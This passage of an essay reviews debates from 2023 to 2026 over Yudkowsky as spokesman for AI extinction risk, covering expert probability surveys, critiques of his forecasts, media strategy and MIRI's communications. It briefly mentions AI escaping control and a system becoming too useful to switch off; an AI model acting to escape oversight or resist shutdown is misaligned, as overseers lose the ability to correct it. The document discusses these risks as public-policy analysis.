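Others, in a separate thread, were dismayed. Several had read the comments on the video, where some of the most popular called Yudkowsky a poor communicator, too technical and too fond of metaphors. One listener had spent most of the episode "tearing my hair out in frustration" because Yudkowsky kept answering Klein's questions with analogies that had no obvious connection to them. Klein had suggested that companies can already make AI systems behave roughly as intended, and might continue to do so by correcting them a little at a time. Many listeners probably share that hope, and one user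 thought Yudkowsky seemed too disdainful of it to engage. Another thought his favourite comparison, between training an AI and biological evolution, only persuades people who already think in evolutionary terms.

Users in these threads expected listeners to come away confused, and hardly anyone complained about Yudkowsky's certainty. This differs from the failure Herd described in 2023. A confused listener has no particular reason to join a camp of opponents and might still be open to the next person who explains the problem. Some users blamed the format. One thought Yudkowsky had done better in longer interviews, where he had time to find out what the host did not understand and build an analogy around it. When he asked hosts to imagine themselves as the escaped AI, you could hear them start to think.

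Reports from outside the community conflicted, as they had two years earlier. One user's friend, a fan of Klein, said without prompting that he had not understood what Yudkowsky was saying. The boss of another user's girlfriend had no set opinion beforehand and found the interview convincing.

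## Whether Yudkowsky's views represented the field

Even people who enjoyed Yudkowsky's interviews could come away with a mistaken idea of what AI safety researchers believe, because he thought extinction was nearly certain and most of his colleagues did not. A more charming speaker with the same opinions would have misled more listeners, since more would have believed him. The complaint that his views were unrepresentative therefore holds even if Herd was wrong about polarization.

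When Doocy raised the subject at the White House, he said only that an expert from MIRI was predicting that everyone would die. Viewers could not tell from this whether other experts agreed, and might well have assumed they did.

### Rebutting the most famous version

People worry about AI risk with different degrees of confidence and for different reasons. Yudkowsky expected the first superhuman AI to kill everyone because nobody knew how to control it. Another researcher might expect current methods to work nine times out of ten and worry about the one-in-ten chance that they fail.

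Suppose a critic who has heard only Yudkowsky's case for AI risk finds good evidence that current methods usually work. The critic can fairly conclude that extinction is not near-certain. But a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% already believed that, and a 10% chance is still alarming. The critic would be wrong to announce that the case for AI risk has collapsed, though this is an easy mistake for someone who thinks Yudkowsky's case was the only one. The Bankless hosts made the mistake easier with their episode titles, *We're All Gonna Die* and *We're Not Going to Die*, which leave out the view that extinction is possible but not certain.

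Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, had noticed that optimists rarely engaged with the pessimists' specific arguments, so he wrote a post that went through Yudkowsky's interview on the Bankless podcast in order and explained where he disagreed. Pope did not claim that refuting Yudkowsky would bring the risk to zero, but he did treat the interview as the case that an optimist needed to answer. One reader granted his argument, then asked what would happen if somebody deliberately trained an AI to behave badly, adding that this might be outside the post's scope.

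TeddyW, the developer the TIME article had offended, came closer to the mistake by writing as if people had to choose between Yudkowsky's predictions and the developers' optimism. That left out Linch's contacts at the AI companies, who thought doom was possible but unlikely.

### His estimate and other people's

Yudkowsky was near the high end of a very wide range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of AI risk and puts his above 95%. Holden Karnofsky, a leading funder of AI safety work, is at 50%, and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, is at 46%. Bengio is at 20%, Hinton is at 10–20%, and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist and sceptic, is below 0.01%. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also gave high estimates, of above 80% and 99.9% respectively.

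These figures are only roughly comparable, because some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others include a permanent loss of control. Yudkowsky meant literal extinction, the narrower definition, so his estimate would probably differ even more from the others if everyone used the same definition.

It isn't clear that Yudkowsky spoke for his own institute, MIRI, either. Only five of its researchers answered an anonymous survey in 2021, and most of the staff did not reply. Two of the five estimated the risk from AI at between 96% and 98%.

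AI researchers in general were much less worried. In October 2023, after a spring and summer of publicity about AI risk, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They gave different respondents different versions of the extinction question. One version, answered by 1,321 people, asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with the answers of an audience at Harvard who had chosen to attend an event about the subject. Their median answer before the event was around 50%.

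The researchers' mean is so far above their median because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. So the typical researcher thought Yudkowsky was far too pessimistic, but didn't think his worry was baseless.

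AI Impacts, which ran the survey, got responses from only about 15% of the people it invited. One EA Forum user suspected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI had ignored the invitation, which would make the true median lower still. The organisers found that most groups had responded at similar rates, but they couldn't check the opinions of people who never answered. Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In another 2023 survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute, people gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage, and a figure about 750,000 times smaller when asked for an answer in the form "1 in X".

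AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon. The newest similar survey is from May and June 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of AI experts about a catastrophe in which AI causes more than 10% of humanity to die within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if progress is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The question was not specifically about extinction, and it would not count a future in which humans survive but lose control.

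People who work on existential risk gave higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in that field estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The median estimate was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Nine people answered 70% or higher, but Yudkowsky would still have been an outlier in this group. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views.

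### Garfinkel on deference

The complaint predates the podcasts. In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who put existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, responded to the "Death With Dignity" announcement with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022). He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject. He worried about newcomers to the community, who tend to defer to famous figures and may not know how much opinions vary. Podcast listeners in 2023 knew even less than these newcomers about the range of opinion.

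Garfinkel based his argument on Yudkowsky's track record, using six examples that he himself called cherry-picked. Two are fairly clear failures. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI more capable than humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The other examples are more debatable. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that would improve itself with little computing power. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had treated several early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had large gaps, and that he had never publicly reckoned with this record.

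A forecaster of extinction can't build up a good record on that question, because nobody would survive a correct forecast. The technological forecasts are therefore better evidence than the failed prediction of doom, since nanotechnology could have arrived by 2010 without killing anyone. But there are only a few of these forecasts, and Garfinkel chose them because they were bad. He later conceded that his post hadn't properly supported its conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky.

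Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, called that conclusion "transparently false". He argued that most people have no embarrassing predictions because they never made any large claims, and that anyone breaking new ground will have a mixed track record. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident. But he thought that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had done better than almost anyone at identifying them. Garfinkel answered that Yudkowsky could be an unusually original thinker without his probabilities deserving unusual weight. He said the community already took AI risk seriously, so it now needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

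Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, gave an example of why the estimated chance of doom from AI matters. Preventing a pandemic that would end humanity is only worthwhile if AI doesn't end humanity first. A 50% chance of doom from AI halves the value of that work. A 99.99% chance, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, divides it by 10,000. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%, which would still divide the value by twenty. A funder who mistook Yudkowsky's estimate for the field's could stop funding biosecurity altogether.

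The exact risk estimate matters less for most of the public. A voter can support AI regulation as easily at 5% as at 99%, and lilly's four friends wanted more caution without settling on any figure. The estimate matters much more for the proposal in the TIME article, which one LessWrong reader had considered deranged if the risk was 1% but worth supporting if it was above 50%.

### Omnizoid's broader attack

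Omnizoid (2023), a philosophy student and former admirer of Yudkowsky, reused several of Garfinkel's examples in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* and reached a harsher verdict. Omnizoid had come to believe that Yudkowsky was persuasive only on subjects the reader knew nothing about. The August post concentrates on consciousness, decision theory and whether animals have experiences. Omnizoid claimed no expertise in AI, relied on another critic for that subject, and admitted not knowing what one of the technical terms in that critic's argument meant.

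Errors about philosophy are weak evidence about AI, but one of the alleged errors closely resembles the mistake that people feared critics of AI risk would make. Some philosophers argue that we can conceive of a "zombie", a being physically identical to a person but without consciousness, and that consciousness must therefore be more than physical. Yudkowsky attacked this argument by refuting the view that consciousness has no effect on the physical world. David Chalmers, the argument's best-known defender, had told him years earlier that it doesn't require that view, which is much easier to refute. Omnizoid concluded that Yudkowsky had refuted one version of the argument but not the others.

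Yudkowsky replied on the EA Forum that the philosophers were confused. A zombie talks about consciousness just as we do, so whatever it lacks cannot cause the talking, and in his view the other versions therefore fail too. Whether or not he is right, a critic of AI risk who has refuted Yudkowsky's forecast and wants to dismiss the milder ones needs the same kind of argument, one showing that they depend on the same premise.

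He declined to answer the rest of the post because it opened with personal attacks. Several LessWrong users also found the tone off-putting, and some thought the examples were poor because experts disagree about all three subjects. A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness thought Yudkowsky was wrong about zombies, but considered the error subtle and similar to ones many philosophers had made. The commenter still found Yudkowsky's confidence about AI doom "genuinely crazy".

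Omnizoid nevertheless believed that Yudkowsky had probably done more good than harm by "sounding the alarm about AI, which is a genuine risk". Garfinkel thought AI might deserve more attention than any other existential risk, and Pope still put the risk at 5%. All three took the danger seriously but rejected Yudkowsky's confidence. But they had spent years around the subject and knew there were other versions of the argument for AI risk, so their views are weak evidence of what a newcomer would conclude.

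### Speaking only for himself

According to a LessWrong user who reported his remarks on Twitter, Yudkowsky said that he did not represent his followers or their interests and that thinking in those terms does not work. Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky was not asking for deference and had often warned against too much of it.

Yudkowsky was less careful in print to distinguish his views from the field's. In the TIME article he wrote that "many researchers steeped in these issues, including myself" expected everyone to die. This was true if "many" meant dozens, but a reader could easily take it to mean most. He could have added, without weakening his argument, that most of his colleagues gave much lower odds. An interviewer could also have pointed this out.

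Replacing him with a moderate would create the same problem in reverse. A spokesman who put the risk at 15% would misstate the views of Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy and the nine summit attendees who put it at 70% or above, and listeners would not learn that some well-informed people think the situation is close to hopeless. Yudkowsky could not fill the role by quoting a lower figure either, because he would be lying. Garfinkel thought that extreme estimates lead some people to dismiss the whole concern, but he insisted that nobody should misrepresent their own estimate.

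An average of experts' estimates is also a poor substitute for examining their arguments. Suppose ten engineers assess a bridge. Nine look at it from the road and put the chance of collapse at 5%, while the tenth climbs underneath, finds a crack and says 99%. The average is about 14%, which none of them believes, and anyone about to drive across should ask to see the crack. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many of those highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, much like the engineers on the road. The people who have studied those ideas closely are not a neutral sample either because, as Garfinkel pointed out, those who find the arguments convincing are more likely to stay and work on them. Pope and others also disputed whether Yudkowsky had found a crack.

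### What a representative would represent

If the public face should hold the median view, Yudkowsky is disqualified, but the choice of successor depends on whose median is used. The median among AI researchers at large was 5% in 2023, and the people closest to that are Pope and Garfinkel, two of Yudkowsky's critics. The summit's 25% would favor someone more like Bengio. Hinton's 10–20% is close to the researchers' mean. These numbers don't measure whether a person can explain the problem, and a speaker chosen this way would have to be replaced whenever opinion moved. The extinction statement of May 2023 avoided this problem by giving no probability.

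If the representative should instead be whoever has the strongest argument, the estimate hardly matters. Ngo recommended a post in which Christiano listed his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky, and the long list of agreements suggests that someone can accept much of Yudkowsky's reasoning without sharing his confidence. When a LessWrong user later asked for a complete, referenced version of Yudkowsky's case, Ngo offered a paper he had written with two colleagues. Christiano and Ngo would both be strong candidates by this standard. Yudkowsky might be one too, but only for people who already find his argument sound.

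Yudkowsky has the best claim to be the public face of AI risk if the role should go to whoever gave the earliest warning. Garfinkel named him and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the two people most responsible for developing and popularizing concern about AI risk. One commenter first called Yudkowsky the best person in the world to listen to on the subject from about 2004 to 2014, then decided Bostrom had probably been slightly better. The commenter advised readers to take from Yudkowsky "we're probably doomed" but not "99% chance of doom".

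In his later reflections, Garfinkel doubted that being first makes someone a good judge of the odds. He suggested that the first person to take the Covid lab-leak theory seriously isn't necessarily the best person to ask whether it is true. Such a person may be early simply because they become certain quickly, and may then grow attached to the theory. Garfinkel saw some evidence of good judgement in people who were dismissive at first and later changed their minds, and gave Karnofsky as an example.

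## Calls for calmer, better prepared or better credentialed speakers

People who disliked Yudkowsky's interviews asked for four remedies, often more than one in the same comment. Some wanted him to prepare, and some wanted him to pass his invitations to a better speaker. Others wanted professors to speak instead, or wanted MIRI to hire people who understood the media.

These remedies depended on different people. Yudkowsky could have prepared without asking anyone, but he could give an invitation to someone else only if the host accepted the substitute, and a professor would have to be willing to appear. Hiring a communications department at MIRI would not necessarily change who gave the interviews.

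### Campaign properly or stay out of sight

In April 2023 a LessWrong user compared mass attention to the Eye of Sauron, the enemy's searching gaze in *The Lord of the Rings*. The user argued that someone who writes in TIME, appears on popular podcasts and comes up at a White House briefing is no longer talking to a select few and has to act accordingly. They thought MIRI should either avoid mass attention completely or commit to a thorough, strategic campaign for public opinion, which they called "memetic warfare". They said MIRI was instead in a "weird middle ground", with Yudkowsky spending hours arguing with strangers on Twitter.

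The author did not place all the responsibility on Yudkowsky, who had already done more than anyone could expect of most people, and asked where "the other adults in the room" were. But the author thought Yudkowsky was the best person to take many of the most powerful steps, which somewhat weakened the call for others to step forward.

The argument depends on the assumption that clumsy publicity is worse than none, which nobody had shown. Staying out of sight was also no longer possible by April, because the TIME article had already been published. On 24 July 2023 the author added a note withdrawing support for some unspecified sections but maintaining that the central dilemma remained.

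One of the post's examples shows how hard it was to tell good campaigning from bad. The author thought Yudkowsky had refused to engage with Elon Musk on Twitter, and that a man who would spend $44 billion on a social media company might be open to spending money on AI safety. Commenters replied that Yudkowsky had engaged by truthfully telling Musk that the money would be hard to use well. They added that Musk's last attempt to help had produced OpenAI.

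### Notes, rehearsal and an editor

One commenter gave the Lex Fridman interview about 4 out of 10. Yudkowsky had brought no notes, no quotations from respected AI scientists and no stock of ready analogies, and seemed to be grasping for them on the spot. The commenter wanted to know how he compared with what he could have done after 80 hours of preparation with friends and colleagues. By the commenter's estimate, the episode would take up about six million hours of human attention, which would mean two million people listening to all three hours. Even if the true figure were a hundredth of that, 80 hours would have been a small price for a noticeably better interview. (The commenter was guessing that Yudkowsky had not prepared, and nobody in the thread knew.)

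Another user thought that proofreading could have prevented the confusion over nuclear weapons in the TIME article. This is the best example in favor of preparation, because the fault was specific and easy to fix. If an editor had asked Yudkowsky to clarify who would be firing at whom, he could have avoided the need for his later denial without softening his proposal.

Others gave nearly the opposite advice. *Keep Making AI Safety News*, a post of 31 March 2023, urged people to accept any interview, debate or cable news segment they were offered. It argued that staying in the news mattered much more than choosing words carefully and avoiding hostile reporters, and cited Pete Buttigieg, who went from small-town mayor to household name and then cabinet secretary by saying yes to everyone.

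One person objected in a long reply that interviewers push guests into roles, such as the enemy of the AI companies, and that it takes effort for guests not to say things they will later regret. The same person thought readers respected the TIME article because Yudkowsky sounded the way he always does, and would have respected it less if he had been careless. *Keep Making AI Safety News* also did not mention how publicity could backfire.

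Its author answered some of this in a second post a few days later, arguing that the public knew so little about AI risk that it would not notice a technical slip, and would remember little beyond the claim that AI could kill everyone. The author guessed that fewer than 25% of news pieces would be hostile, and that fewer than 25% of readers would react with hostility to the rest. Even within those limits, if every piece had the same number of readers, up to 44% of readings could involve a hostile article or a hostile reader.

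Linch, who had discussed developers' motives in comments on the TIME article, worried instead that someone who hears that AI is powerful and dangerous may remember only that it is powerful and decide to build it. People worried about safety had started DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so this had arguably happened three times already. Better preparation by speakers would only partly help, since the founders of those companies had understood the warning.

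Two listeners' reactions to Yudkowsky's 2025 interview with Ezra Klein offer a little evidence on whether preparation helped him. One, partway through the interview, was impressed and credited whatever media preparation he had done. Another agreed that he did better than in similar earlier appearances, but only until Klein brought up gradual correction. Rehearsal may have improved his delivery more than how he handled an objection he thought little of.

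### Passing on the invitation

The commenter who gave Yudkowsky 4 out of 10 expected at least an 8 from Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos explaining AI safety, from Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, or from the interviewer Michaël Trazzi. The commenter also suggested Paul Christiano, and said Yudkowsky should use any goodwill he had with Fridman to get one of them onto a future episode. Another user, who had been impressed by Leahy on a different podcast and thought he looked like a "tech wizard", proposed sending a "council of charming doomers" to the media.

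Leahy and Christiano would have addressed different objections to Yudkowsky. Leahy also expected dangerous AI soon, so he could have delivered a similar warning in a more engaging way, but this would have done little for people who thought Yudkowsky was overconfident. Christiano put the risk at about half of Yudkowsky's estimate, so listeners would have heard a different forecast. People who disliked only Yudkowsky's manner had no reason to want that change.

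It is also unclear whether Yudkowsky could have given his invitations away. Herd, in the comment telling him to step aside, admitted not knowing whether this was possible. A host who invites someone because he has appeared on other shows wants that particular guest, and can easily turn down an unknown replacement. But recommending someone for a later episode takes almost no effort, and nobody in the thread mentioned that anyone had asked Fridman. Yudkowsky had told Patel that he had tried "very, very hard" to replace himself, although he seems to have meant finding another researcher of his calibre, which is much harder than finding another podcast guest.

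One user wanted two speakers at once, to keep AI risk from becoming one party's issue. Yudkowsky, or "somebody better at talking to humans than him", would go on conservative programmes and describe AI as alien immigrants who would take everyone's jobs. Someone else would tell liberal audiences that AI was the greatest risk of fascism in history.

Others could not agree on which side needed persuading. One thought advocates should focus on the left, because conservatives already distrusted ChatGPT for its political bias and the left would reject the whole idea if it became a right-wing cause. Another was more worried that the left was coming to see AI safety as a ruse by billionaires to advertise their products. Tailoring the message to each side has a more basic weakness, because each audience can watch the other's clips. A speaker who calls AI an immigrant on one channel and a fascist on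 another will soon have to explain the inconsistency.

When their book came out in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares between them presented its thesis on CNN, ABC News Live and *War Room*, the programme of the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. Yudkowsky then took the same thesis to Klein's liberal audience. Public figures as far apart as Bannon and the actress Whoopi Goldberg endorsed the book, so separate messengers were evidently not needed to reach each camp.

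### Why not Stuart Russell?

In another LessWrong discussion that spring, a self-described outsider could not see why people gave Yudkowsky's opinion so much weight when Stuart Russell was available. Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had backed the open letter. The outsider understood why people had listened to Yudkowsky a decade earlier, when few serious people were working on the problem, but thought Russell now knew more about AI and had proved it with real accomplishments.

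The answers were not very flattering to Yudkowsky. One user said he was just louder than Russell, whose idea of shouting was the open letter, while Yudkowsky then brought up datacenters and military threats. Another wrote that Yudkowsky had founded LessWrong and that the site worked as "a kind of fan club".

A third user wondered whether it made any difference, since Russell was a "doomer" too. The outsider thought it made a great deal of difference, because Russell believed people could solve the problem of controlling AI with enough effort and did not want to see his field destroyed, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide halt backed by airstrikes. Another participant thought Yudkowsky was closer to ordinary people, who feel no great need to create a rival to the human race. Russell had written that nobody had any idea whether GPT-4 forms its own goals. This participant thought a cautious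 world would respond to that with a ban, and that it should not have taken "a semi-outsider like Eliezer" to say so.

Russell's standing got him hearings that Yudkowsky could not get. The Eye of Sauron post complained that Yann LeCun would talk to Russell but refused to talk to LessWrong's side, comparing it to debating creationists. CNN interviewed Russell about the pause on 1 April 2023, three days after the TIME article. So a well-credentialed speaker was already on television during the weeks when people were asking for one, but he was asking for less than Yudkowsky was. Replacing Yudkowsky with Russell would have relieved people who thought the airstrike proposal was deranged, but it would have left those who thought a six-month pause was useless without their only prominent advocate.

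### Kulveit's interviews in Czech

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, had been doing what many of the critics wanted, but in Czech. He had talked about AI risk for about a year in mainstream newspapers and on public radio, national television and popular podcasts. He considered the Czech media a good place to experiment because his mistakes could not spread far, though he could also persuade few people outside the Czech Republic. In 2023 he wrote up what he had learned for the EA Forum.

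Kulveit tried to explain AI risk and answer questions instead of campaigning for a policy. When an interviewer asked why we couldn't just switch a dangerous AI off, he replied that in theory we could also shut down the New York Stock Exchange, but that enough people would always defend it. Listeners don't have to imagine a superintelligence to see from this example how a system might become too useful to turn off. He was reluctant to describe any single disaster, because people would think of a way to prevent that one and feel reassured. He compared such a conversation to one in which two chimpanzees, neither able to think of a tranquilliser dart, discuss what humans might do to them.

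He also avoided telling people that their children would die. He preferred to talk about humanity losing control of its future, and liked a colleague's comparison of humanity to a herd of cows whose fate is up to the farmer. He thought that terrified people don't think clearly about the problem, and that a movement built on doom will reward gloomy forecasts and be slow to recognise a solution. A reader answered that these drawbacks were far smaller than the benefit of having many people take the danger seriously.

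Kulveit's manner came from his beliefs about AI. He expected it to advance continuously, with warning signs along the way, and thought it possible but unlikely that a single system would take over. He acknowledged that this view might be easier to explain than a sudden takeover. Yudkowsky could have used Kulveit's stock exchange example, but he could not honestly have told people to expect warnings and a gradual loss of control.

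Kulveit thought the Czech debate was marginally more sensible than the English one and that his interviews had "perhaps" contributed. He had no way of checking, and Czech journalists may just have had fewer alarming speakers to quote. Speaking calmly did not get him especially calm headlines. One, in machine translation, attributes to a "scientist" the claim that AI is more likely than nuclear war to destroy us.

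For English-language media, Kulveit recommended finding more people to represent the field's various views, ideally academics or employees of technology companies outside the race to build advanced AI. He turned down most interview requests himself. A few speakers this selective would leave plenty of airtime for people who accept interviews more readily.

### MIRI's communications team

MIRI had a communications manager by about May 2023, within weeks of the complaints. A year later, MIRI (2024) reported in its communications strategy that several people had advised the manager to be more diplomatic, and to build up credibility rather than risk it by being weird. MIRI said it would not follow this advice. Many other organisations already took the pragmatic approach, and MIRI believed that their staff often agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. It also thought that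 audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message would persuade governments to halt AI development.

This defence of candour is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the people who wanted Yudkowsky to bring notes, since a speaker can be blunt and still have a good reply ready for the most common objection. Advisers irritated MIRI's manager by treating its staff as "country bumpkins" in need of basic media training, but MIRI admits in the strategy that it was new to communications and very likely making some mistakes.

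MIRI partly agreed with the critics about Yudkowsky's fame. It was not trying to increase his reach, "quite the opposite", because his limited time, energy and endurance were already holding MIRI back. It wanted to diversify its public face and was prepared to invest heavily in "a spokesperson who is not Eliezer" if it could find one.

MIRI had difficulty finding a new spokesperson because it wanted excellent communicators who used only valid arguments and shared its outlook. The last condition excluded most of the field. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes MIRI as increasingly isolated from other AI safety researchers, whom it considers delusional about the odds. When a grant-maker asked why he should fund MIRI instead of a group with many Harvard graduates or one with Geoffrey Hinton as its spokesperson, MIRI cited its moral clarity.

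One of its recruits, Mitch, had taught high school English for nineteen years. He described the work in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* in December 2024. The team would not use arguments it knew to be weak, ask for more than it wanted as a bargaining tactic, or take swipes at political opponents. It tried to sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warranted. Mitch was disappointed by the team's output over the previous six months and admitted that readers might be too. The staff struggled to meet such high standards, particularly when writing for people who wouldn't work through a dense passage.

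Twenty months later, Herd was still arguing for modesty, and replied that MIRI should report the range of expert opinion instead of its own view. Herd suggested saying that some experts put the risk at 99% and others at 1%, so collectively we don't know, and argued that a chance of around 50% would alarm people enough. A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, answered that MIRI speaks only for itself and that other bodies exist to represent a consensus. Herd's proposal is also flawed because expert opinion isn't spread evenly between 1% and 99%. The median AI researcher in 2023 said 5%, so a spokesperson who said 50% would overstate the field's median estimate tenfold.

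In February 2025, Thane Ruthenis also noted the low output in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, seeing few results from MIRI's change of focus apart from the TIME article and a few of Yudkowsky's podcasts. (The article in fact came before the communications team.) Ruthenis thought advocates were addressing the wrong people, because persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject and are hearing the case for the first time. Machine learning researchers, American officials and heavy Twitter users had all heard the case and made up their minds, but most of the general public hadn't. Ruthenis therefore thought advocates should seek out comedians, newspapers and podcasts with broad audiences, and wanted more pieces like the TIME article, which many of the 2023 critics wished had never been written.

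The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that has tried to inform the public about such risks since 2021, agreed about the public but disagreed about who should be the messenger. In the group's research, a leading AI professor speaking in a trusted media outlet seemed to work best, so the founder wanted advocates to get Hinton, Bengio and Russell into the biggest media as often as possible. Another commenter described workers whose bosses were forcing useless AI tools on them. To these workers, anyone who says that AI is improving rapidly sounds like the boss, so a professor could run into that reaction as easily as Yudkowsky.

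### Nate Soares as co-author and speaker

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, came closest to being its second public face. He wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky and shared the interviews. In *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argued that advocates do damage when they say the risk deserves attention even if it is really small, since hardly anyone who has studied it thinks it is small. He thought they should say outright that the race to superintelligence is "ridiculously risky". Because Soares held much the same opinion as Yudkowsky, having him speak could satisfy people who disliked Yudkowsky's manner, but not those who thought he was too confident.

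Reporters still focused on Yudkowsky. A New York Times profile, *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), published just before the book, opens with him telling the reporter there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him, and mentions Soares further down as the co-author. A project MIRI had planned made Yudkowsky more famous at a time when MIRI said it was trying to rely on him less.

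The division of labour changed more in private. In its fundraising appeal at the end of that year, MIRI (2025) reported that its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers had handled most of its meetings with policymakers. The communications team had grown to about seven people, including both authors, and was still seeking more spokespeople. The book had reached number seven on the New York Times non-fiction list, although reviewers were often polarized. MIRI also wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments and formats worked, which apparently nobody was doing full time after two and a half years of professional communications.

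### Asking researchers to speak up

By 2025 some people were blaming the shortage of other speakers on the researchers themselves. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau (2025) argued that people who had joined AI companies to make them safer, but privately thought the race should stop, should say so in public. They added that the rest of the community should be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who kept quiet. Buteau reconstructed a conversation he had with several friends at such companies, in which the typical friend was afraid of losing face with colleagues, and possibly of losing the job.

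Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, described the constraints on employees in more detail. Large companies let employees speak to journalists but expect them to be careful, and their press offices often want to edit podcasts before release. An employee who causes trouble will probably lose permission to give interviews, and risks being fired only if they continue anyway. Nanda also disagreed with the demand itself, because he did not think a ban was politically feasible. He doubted that even fifty company employees, out of thousands, would ever call for one, and thought a few more people would add little when Hinton was already saying it.

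His main opponent in the thread, apparently Soares, thought as few as twelve respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. They could mention in passing, at the start of a technical interview, that they would prefer the whole world to stop. If a company silenced them for that, they would do better to leave and tell the public why.

Experiences varied between companies. An Anthropic employee called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" in the same thread and reported saying similar things at work with few social consequences. Other employees weren't holding back warnings. One person at OpenAI thought dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity and would happily have banned it in advance, but considered disaster in the next few decades very unlikely and opposed a ban or pause on AI in general. Interviewers looking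 inside the companies for someone with better credentials who shared Yudkowsky's views would often have met someone who sincerely disagreed with him.

Fear of an employer doesn't fully explain silence either. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* describes a statement circulated mostly to safety researchers outside the leading companies, some of whom declined to sign although they agreed with it. In October 2025, in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Max Tegmark invited company employees who feared a backlash to email him a promise to sign a public statement on superintelligence if five, ten or some other number of their colleagues did. This protects employees from being the only one at their company to sign, but it can't help those who dislike publicity or disagree with the text.

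Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, described the same reticence in organisations in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). He wrote that almost all the think tanks whose staff talked freely to him about extinction obscured the subject in public. CeSIA had removed the page on risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now regretted. He had also watched about ten organisations draft a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk, because they feared officials would stop reading. Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI made a similar complaint in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), writing that policy groups worry about respectability when most politicians and members of the public have never heard of the danger.

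Segerie suggested that organisations unwilling to name the risk should invite someone who will. He admired a group that had organised large events around the international AI summits, where officials had to listen to Roman Yampolskiy's near-certain forecast of doom and some left shaken. Segerie wanted respectable people to host blunt speakers, whereas the critics in 2023 had wanted respectable people to speak in their place.

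### Neighbours instead of professors

By 2026 some advocates wanted speakers with less expertise. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argued that people in the field had talked mostly to each other and needed ordinary people to carry their message. John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore who runs the AI Risk Network, wanted "an army of surrogates who are regular people", each speaking in their own community. He had known nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's TIME article, which drew him into the movement although it had been expected to put outsiders off.

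Listeners assume that a professor knows more than they do, while they trust a neighbour to share their worries and have no hidden motive. The neighbour is at a disadvantage on technical questions and is not necessarily calmer. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he called walking to the AI labs and burning them down the "proper reaction". Sherman regretted the wording and said he had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

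Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposed building a popular movement at all. He considered expert credibility one of the field's best assets and feared that a badly run movement would waste it. Crowds turn out over datacenters and children's safety, so extinction could drop off the list of demands. Alex McCoy, who organises the left for the advocacy group Humans First, replied that Congress would legislate on AI regardless and would listen to whichever organised groups showed up. Leicht is right that a local speaker will usually start with local worries, and Sherman accepted this, calling them "side roads" to the destination.

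A few people were already training new messengers. Akshyae Singh had founded the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who make videos about AI safety for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. One of its fellows was Michaël Trazzi, whom the LessWrong commenter had wanted on Lex Fridman's podcast three years earlier. In March 2026 Trazzi organised a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Soares spoke at the protest, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

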